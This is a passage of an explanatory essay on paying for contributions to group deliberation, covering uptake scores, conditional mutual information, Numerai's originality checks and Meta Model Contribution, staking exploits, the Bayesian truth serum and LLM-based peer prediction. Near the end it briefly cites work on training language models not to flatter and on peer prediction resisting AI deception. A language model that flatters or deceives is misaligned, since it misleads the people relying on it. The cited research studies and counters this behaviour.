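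The agents also ignored the votes on their own posts. Li and colleagues found that an agent's later posts were no more inclined to resemble its popular posts over its unpopular ones than when the votes were shuffled. Among agents like these, counting replies would record a lot of uptake even though the agents hardly influenced one another. Measuring lasting change in what participants say is a stricter test, but it takes longer and would still miss a listener who changed a vote without saying so.

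### Whether uptake returns the decision to the majority

The novelty bonus was meant to protect dissenters, but every measure of uptake scores a comment by what other people do with it, and most of those people belong to the majority.

Suppose 18 of the 20 residents favour the closure and would rather not discuss the May figures. Of the next ten comments, nine stay on safety and one, from an ally, discusses trade with the same mixture of topics as the comment giving the figures. The resonance is then 0.09 bits, compared with 0.76 when the whole group engaged. If nobody takes up the figures, they score zero, the same as random words. The dissenter most needed a high score in this situation, but got a low one even though takings really had fallen by a fifth.

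How much power the majority gets depends on what counts as uptake. With topic resonance, the majority decides only which subjects get attention, so even people who argue against an objection raise its score. *DeliChess* counts reasoning as taken up if someone agrees with it or begins to coordinate a decision, but not if someone answers it with a counterargument. A bonus based on that rule would reward dissenters mainly when the others came to agree with them. Demszky and colleagues' measure lies between the two, because it scores how closely a reply depends on a comment, and a reply that rejects the comment can still depend on it closely.

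A designer could weaken the majority's control over the bonus by requiring only one substantive reply from somebody on the other side. One open-minded neighbour would then be enough, and further replies would not increase the bonus, which would also limit the reward for starting a long quarrel. But a single angry reply would also satisfy the rule, and a majority that had agreed to stay silent could still withhold the bonus.

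Uptake may be more useful for deciding what to reread than for deciding whom to pay. Before the vote, a moderator could list the comments that were relevant and new but had almost no resonance. The list would contain some nonsense that passed the relevance check, some points everyone accepted at once, like the notice period, and perhaps the May figures. The residents could sort the comments in a few minutes, and nobody would earn anything by being listed.

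## Paying for what a contribution adds to the group's answer

Novelty, relevance and uptake scores compare a contribution with other text, so they can't show whether the contribution is true. If the right answer will eventually become known, the designer can instead reward each contribution for how far it moved the group's answer towards the right one.

### The information a contribution adds

Conditional mutual information expresses this goal exactly. Let X be the contribution, A the right answer and G the group's record so far. I(X; A | G) is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about A for someone who has already read G. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, give a definition equivalent to

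I(X; A | G) = Σ P(x, a, g) log₂ [P(x, a | g) / (P(x | g) P(a | g))].

The sum runs over every combination of contribution, answer and record. Random words chosen without regard to the street or the discussion are equally probable whatever the answer is, so the numerator and denominator are equal and the logarithm is zero. For a pure repetition, the record already determines the comment, so P(x | g) is 1 and the logarithm is also zero.

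Suppose the residents want to know whether closing the street would seriously harm the shops, and the record supports a probability of 20%. There is a 90% chance that the May takings fell if the closure would do serious harm, and a 15% chance if it wouldn't. Looking up the takings then provides 0.30 bits of information about the answer on average, but posting them again after a trader has already done so provides none.

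This is an average over everything the takings might have shown. To pay for a single comment, the moderator could ask the group for its forecast before and after it. When the answer arrives, the payment is

log₂ (probability of the right answer after the comment / probability before it).

| Comment | Forecast of serious harm | Payment if the closure does harm | Payment if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
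| Repetition | Stays at 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Random words | Stays at 20% | 0 | 0 |
| The shops' takings in May | 20% to 60% | +1.58 | −1.00 |
| The false claim that almost every customer drives | 20% to 90% | +2.17 | −3.00 |

If the random words did move the group away from a sound forecast of 20%, their author would lose money on average. The payment also fixes a flaw in Bayesian surprise, which rewards both a false claim and its correction. Here the payments for the claim and the correction cancel out, whatever the answer turns out to be.

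A trader who posts the May figures loses a bit if the closure proves harmless, even though the figures are true. The trader gains on average, but a cautious trader might prefer to keep quiet. Order also matters, because if two traders have the same figures, the first to post them gets the whole payment.

### Numerai's originality rules

The hedge fund Numerai has worked on the same problem for years, with real money. It gives entrants disguised stock market data, collects their predictions and combines them into a "Meta Model" that guides its trading. Numerai explains in *A New Data Science Competition Where Being Different Pays* that it needs variety because only the first one or two of 1,000 similar predictions are really useful.

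Numerai's early rules rewarded difference directly. In the forum thread *How was the tournament at the beginning of numerai*, a participant who joined in August 2016 recalls an "originality" title. One person held it until somebody uploaded more original predictions, and scores depended partly on how long each person had held it. Entrants had no money at risk, and some uploaded thousands of random predictions, often through several accounts. Random predictions could have won either the title or a lucky score for accuracy, and one person's memory doesn't establish which of these the uploaders wanted.

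By September 2017, Numerai required every paid entry to pass three checks, whose code philipcmonk (2017) released on its behalf:

- **Originality:** the predictions must differ from those already submitted.
- **Consistency:** they must beat a coin toss in at least three quarters of the test periods.
- **Concordance:** the predictions for different parts of the data must look like the work of the same model, which catches people who copy the published answers for the test periods.

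Consistency is only a weak quality threshold. FastML's *Revisiting Numerai* puts the number of test periods at 12. If random predictions had an even chance of passing each one, about 7% would pass at least nine. Someone who uploaded thousands of them would get hundreds through this check.

The originality check required an entry's correlation with every earlier entry to be below 0.95 and the overall spread of its predicted values to differ from theirs. The spread requirement ignores which stock gets which value, so an entrant might pass it just by moving every prediction closer to 50%. The correlation requirement allows a copy with added noise, since noise with a standard deviation about a third of the original's brings the correlation down to 0.95.

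Because the check looked only at earlier entries, entrants also raced to submit first. FastML describes a rush to download new data at midnight. Simple models took about ten seconds to build, so the people with the fastest internet connections won. Most entrants still passed, but when two people had the same idea, the slower one failed despite doing the same work.

### Meta Model Contribution

Numerai later began to score what an entry adds to the combined prediction. The first version of Meta Model Contribution (MMC) removed each entrant from the Meta Model and measured how much worse it became. In *MMC(2)*, Numerai replaced this with the method it still uses. The current calculation, set out in Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)*, has four steps:

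1. Rank the entrant's predictions and convert the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Do the same to the Meta Model's predictions.
3. Subtract from the entrant's predictions the part that the Meta Model can account for.
4. Take the covariance of the remainder with the actual outcome.

If s is the entrant's converted predictions and m the Meta Model's, Numerai's *Definitions* gives the remainder in step 3 as

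s′ = s − m (s · m) / (m · m).

A copy of the Meta Model leaves no remainder and scores zero. Noise leaves nearly all of itself, but its covariance with the outcome is zero on average. Using covariance instead of correlation keeps the score small when the remainder is small. With the outcome also scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the whole calculation reduces to

MMC = r(s, outcome) − r(s, m) × r(m, outcome),

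where r is a correlation. Suppose the Meta Model's correlation with the outcome is 0.03. An entry that does equally well but has a correlation of 0.9 with the Meta Model scores 0.003. An entry unrelated to the Meta Model scores 0.01 even if its own correlation with the outcome is only 0.01.

MMC is a simplified version of conditional mutual information. If all the variables are jointly normal, MMC is zero exactly when conditional mutual information is. But mutual information can't be negative, because reliably wrong predictions are still informative to anyone who knows to reverse them. MMC penalises such predictions, which makes sense for a fund that uses predictions as submitted.

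Numerai now combines MMC with ordinary accuracy. According to Numerai's *Scoring*, rounds opening from 6 November 2026 pay 8 times an entry's correlation with the outcome plus 32 times its contribution. Both scores first remove the part of the entry explained by a fixed set of other signals. Numerai had earlier planned to pay for contribution alone. In the replies to its *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only*, participants feared that everyone would keep rebuilding their models to chase whatever the group currently lacked, making the Meta Model swing back and forth.

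### The dispute over bad rounds

In the thread *MMC Calculation "Punishes" Originality During Meta-Model Burns*, participants complained that MMC favoured conformists whenever the group did badly. ("Burns" are rounds in which entrants lose money.) If the Meta Model's correlation with the outcome is negative, the formula adds to an entry's score instead of subtracting from it, and it adds most to entries that resemble the Meta Model. The table shows four entries from round 218, when participants put the Meta Model's correlation at roughly −0.03.

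| Entry | Correlation with outcome | Correlation with Meta Model | MMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very similar to the group | −0.0100 | 0.91 | +0.0159 |
| Much less similar | +0.0025 | 0.31 | +0.0133 |
| Fairly similar | −0.0151 | 0.69 | +0.0027 |
| The previous entry reversed | +0.0151 | −0.69 | −0.0027 |

The first entry was wrong but got a higher MMC than the second, which was slightly right. The last entry had the best correlation with the outcome but the lowest MMC.

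In the same thread, Numerai replied with a hypothetical round in which the Meta Model scores −0.05. Random noise happens to score −0.01, and a slightly improved near-copy of the Meta Model scores −0.04. The noise scores higher than the near-copy, but adding the noise to the Meta Model would make it worse, while adding the near-copy would improve it.

The mathematics supports Numerai. If the fund mixes a tiny amount of an entry into the Meta Model, the change in the Meta Model's correlation with the outcome is proportional to the entry's MMC score, in both good and bad rounds. The reversed entry scored badly because most of it only cancelled part of the Meta Model and the rest pointed slightly the wrong way. The cancelling weakens the group's predictions without changing their order, so it doesn't affect the correlation.

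The participants wanted lower similarity to always raise the score when accuracy was equal. Such a rule would reward noise for differing from a group that happened to be wrong. They were right, though, that MMC doesn't reward someone just for being less wrong than everyone else. An exact reversal of the Meta Model scores zero, however wrong the group is. Conditional mutual information likewise gives nothing to a resident who denies whatever the majority says, because the denial can be predicted from the record. If the denial prompts people to give useful reasons, those people get the credit.

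### Why noise pays when only gains count

As with resonance, noise that scores zero on average can still be rewarded if only gains count. If the scores of random entries follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of σ, a payment that ignores negative scores averages 0.4σ per entry. The best of 1,000 random entries will typically score about 3.2σ. So uploading thousands of random entries was a sensible strategy in a tournament where nobody could lose anything.

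Numerai's main defence is to make entrants stake their own money, in a digital currency called NMR. Entries that score well earn more NMR, and Numerai destroys some or all of the stake on entries that score badly. Numerai explains in *Staking* that random entries will sometimes do well by luck, and that willingness to risk a stake is evidence of good faith.

A bonus that pays only for gains can undo this. In *Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered*, Numerai describes three accounts with the same owner that each staked 40 NMR on the same date in October 2019. Their scores added up to zero in every round, so their ordinary gains and losses largely cancelled. But their predictions were highly variable, which made it likely that one account would reach the top of the leaderboard and collect an extra bonus. One did, and within six months the combined 120 NMR had grown to 222. Numerai first proposed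 to take back the winnings but then let the owner keep them, partly because the three stakes had not stayed equal and the owner had therefore taken some risk. It scrapped the bonus, and the contribution payments announced in *MMC Payouts and Other Tweaks* limited gains and losses equally, to 25% of the stake.

The rules of November 2026 are lopsided again, because an entry can gain up to 200% of its stake but can't lose more than 100%. These limits can reward random entries, especially when returns vary widely. If the returns on random entries averaged zero before the limits and had a standard deviation equal to the whole stake, they would earn an average of 7.5% per round. With half that standard deviation, they would earn only 0.4%.

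Numerai scheduled another rule, for rounds opening from 14 November, that reduces the gains but not the losses of entries that change a lot from one round to the next. An entry that changed completely would keep about 0.025% of its gains, so the random entries in the first example would lose an average of 32% of their stake. Someone who submitted the same random ranking every time would avoid the penalty.

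Residents could copy the three accounts. One friend posts that the closure will ruin the shops, another that it will double their trade, and they split whatever the winner earns. Deducting losses removes the profit, but residents then have to risk money to speak.

Stakes also give influence to people with money. The Meta Model weights each entry by its stake and excludes entries without one. One participant calculated that the 50 largest stakers controlled 63% of the model, and that 33 of those 50 had below-average results and together controlled 49%. At the street meeting, the baseline for measuring everyone's contribution would reflect the views of the residents with the most money to bet.

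### Paying without an answer

Rules that reward accurate forecasts need an outcome to compare them with. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) gives the example of a survey about a new product, where no correct opinion exists. When there is no outcome to check, designers can compare people's reports with one another, an approach called peer prediction. Paying only for agreement would encourage everyone to guess the majority's view, so the better methods adjust for how much agreement to expect.

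Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each person two questions. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains, the first asks for the person's own answer and the second for a prediction of how others will answer. People earn something for an accurate prediction, and their own answer earns

log₂ (share who gave that answer / average predicted share).

(The average is a geometric mean.) An answer therefore scores well if it is "surprisingly common". In the example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), half of the people give an answer that the group expected only a quarter to give, so that answer scores one bit.

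Suppose the moderator privately asks 20 residents whether the closure would seriously harm the shops. Eight (40%) say yes, but everyone had predicted that only 20% would. Each yes scores log₂(0.4/0.2), or 1 bit, and each no scores log₂(0.6/0.8), or −0.42 bits, so the minority scores higher than the majority without having to persuade anyone.

If everyone else is honest, an honest answer has the highest expected score, given some assumptions about shared background beliefs. This is because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A resident who expects harm will think that view is more common than the average resident does, and so will expect the group to underestimate it. The guarantee applies to the average over many surveys, so an honest answer can still score worse in a single one. In this example, a resident who tossed a coin would average 0.29 bits,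 more than the honest residents' average of 0.15.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the method to train language models not to flatter, notes that the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero if everybody already knows how common each answer is. The moderator would therefore have to ask before the discussion or any show of hands. The paper also describes a case in which all the answers have converged on one option but the predictions have not. If all 20 residents said no after predicting that 80% would, each would earn 0.32 bits, so a group that had silenced its dissenters would be rewarded for being more unanimous than it had predicted.

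### Mutual information between reports

Kong and Schoenebeck propose paying each person the mutual information between their report and a randomly chosen peer's. Nobody can increase this payment by distorting what they know, because processing a signal can only preserve or destroy the information in it.

Suppose Alice and Bob separately judge whether each of several hundred shops would lose trade. When both answer honestly, each says yes for half the shops, and their answers match for 80% of the shops. The table shows what happens if Alice alone, or both of them, answer in other ways.

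| Strategy | Matching answers | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 80% | 0.28 |
| Alice answers a quarter of the questions at random | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Alice tosses a coin every time | 50% | 0 |
| Alice always says yes | 50% | 0 |
| Both always say yes | 100% | 0 |
| Alice reverses every honest answer | 20% | 0.28 |

If two people are paid for matching answers, they earn the most when both always say yes, but a payment based on mutual information would give them nothing for that. That payment is the same, however, whether people answer honestly or swap yes and no. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no method can pay strictly more for honest answers than for every such relabelling unless the designer knows in advance how people's answers are related.

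Estimating mutual information takes many similar questions, and a street meeting usually has one. Even ten aren't enough if the moderator estimates it by counting answers. If two people answered ten questions by tossing coins, their answers would appear to share 0.09 bits on average, because chance patterns look like information and the estimate can't be negative. A payment based on this estimate would again reward noise, because it would count only gains.

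Coordination is harder to prevent. Alice and Bob could agree to say yes to every shop whose name begins with a letter from A to M. If that covers half the shops, their answers share a full bit of information per question, far more than honest answers would earn, even if neither of them knows anything about trade. The proofs exclude this by assuming that people respond only to their own private information.

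### Peer prediction for free text

The truth serum needs a fixed list of answers, so it would reduce the May figures to a "yes". Language models can apply peer prediction to ordinary writing. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) score a review by the probability that a model gives to another person's review of the same item after reading the first review. Their second version also shows the model a summary of the item, such as a paper's abstract, so a review that only restates the abstract adds little to that probability.

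In a meeting, the summary could be the record so far. Suppose a neighbour's privately written comment has a surprisal of 200 bits given the record, and 190 bits given the record plus your comment. Your comment supplied 10 bits about what the neighbour would write. On average, this reduction estimates I(contribution; neighbour's report | group), which is the original target with the neighbour's report in place of the right answer. Random words and repetition should both score about zero.

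Lu and colleagues tested their scores on restaurant reviews and on reviews of machine-learning papers. Removing information from reviews lowered their average score under the first version. For the papers, human reviews scored higher on average than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's. Including the abstract widened the gap between people and models. These comparisons used averages over many reviews, and the human reviewers weren't trying to score well. Later models may write reviews that are harder to distinguish from human ones.

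Lu and colleagues first had a language model summarise every review in a standard form, so that the scores would not reward a shared writing style. They also cite earlier work on peer grading in which everyone does best by relying on the same low-effort shortcut. Residents who all commented on the most obvious feature of the street could benefit in the same way, unless the record already mentioned it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models and reports that the method resists deception.

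### A fact that only one person knows

All these methods reward a relationship between people's reports. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that if a person's information is independent of what the method compares it with, a constant answer does at least as well as an honest one. This is a problem for the most valuable kind of dissent. If only one trader has seen the May accounts, and none of the neighbours noticed a change, the figures don't help predict what any neighbour will write.

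| Comment | Paid against the outcome | Paid against a neighbour's report |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing | Nothing, given the record |
| Random words | Nothing on average | Nothing on average |
| The May figures, known to one trader | Gains on average | Nothing |
| The May figures, known to several traders | Gains on average | Gains |
| A common false belief that nobody has yet voiced | Loses if the group accepts it | Gains |

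The truth serum can give an answer a negative score. Suppose the trader is the only one of the 20 residents to say that the closure would harm the shops, and everyone had predicted that 10% would say so. The trader's answer scores log₂(0.05/0.10), or −1 bit, while the other 19 residents each get a small positive score. A false belief shared by eight residents could get a bonus in the same survey.

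Peer prediction would therefore give little help to groups like those Mansuri and colleagues studied, in which each member holds some facts privately. The moderator could make the fact less private by asking a second person to inspect the accounts and report separately. The two reports would then agree because both people had seen the accounts. But this takes time, and the moderator has to suspect first that the accounts matter.

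### Questions with no answer to pay against

The answers to some questions arrive too late or not at all. Numerai's current scores take about 12 weeks to become final, and the effects of closing a street could take years to appear. If the residents reject the closure, nobody will find out what it would have done to the shops, so the moderator can't score forecasts about it. A trial closure would provide an answer, but it might be misleading if shoppers behave differently when they know the change is temporary.

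Disputes over values have no such answer even in principle. Residents who agree on every factual forecast, such as whether takings would fall by more than a tenth, may still vote differently because they disagree about whether a safer crossing is worth that loss. The moderator could pay only for contributions to the factual part, but this would encourage people to talk about takings and accidents while neglecting what they care about.

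Peer prediction can still reward residents for stating their values honestly, since it was designed partly for opinions, but it can't show whether a reason deserved to change anyone's mind. If the elderly neighbour describes being afraid to go out alone, some residents may decide that safety matters more to them than they had thought, and no later count of customers or accidents will show whether they were right.
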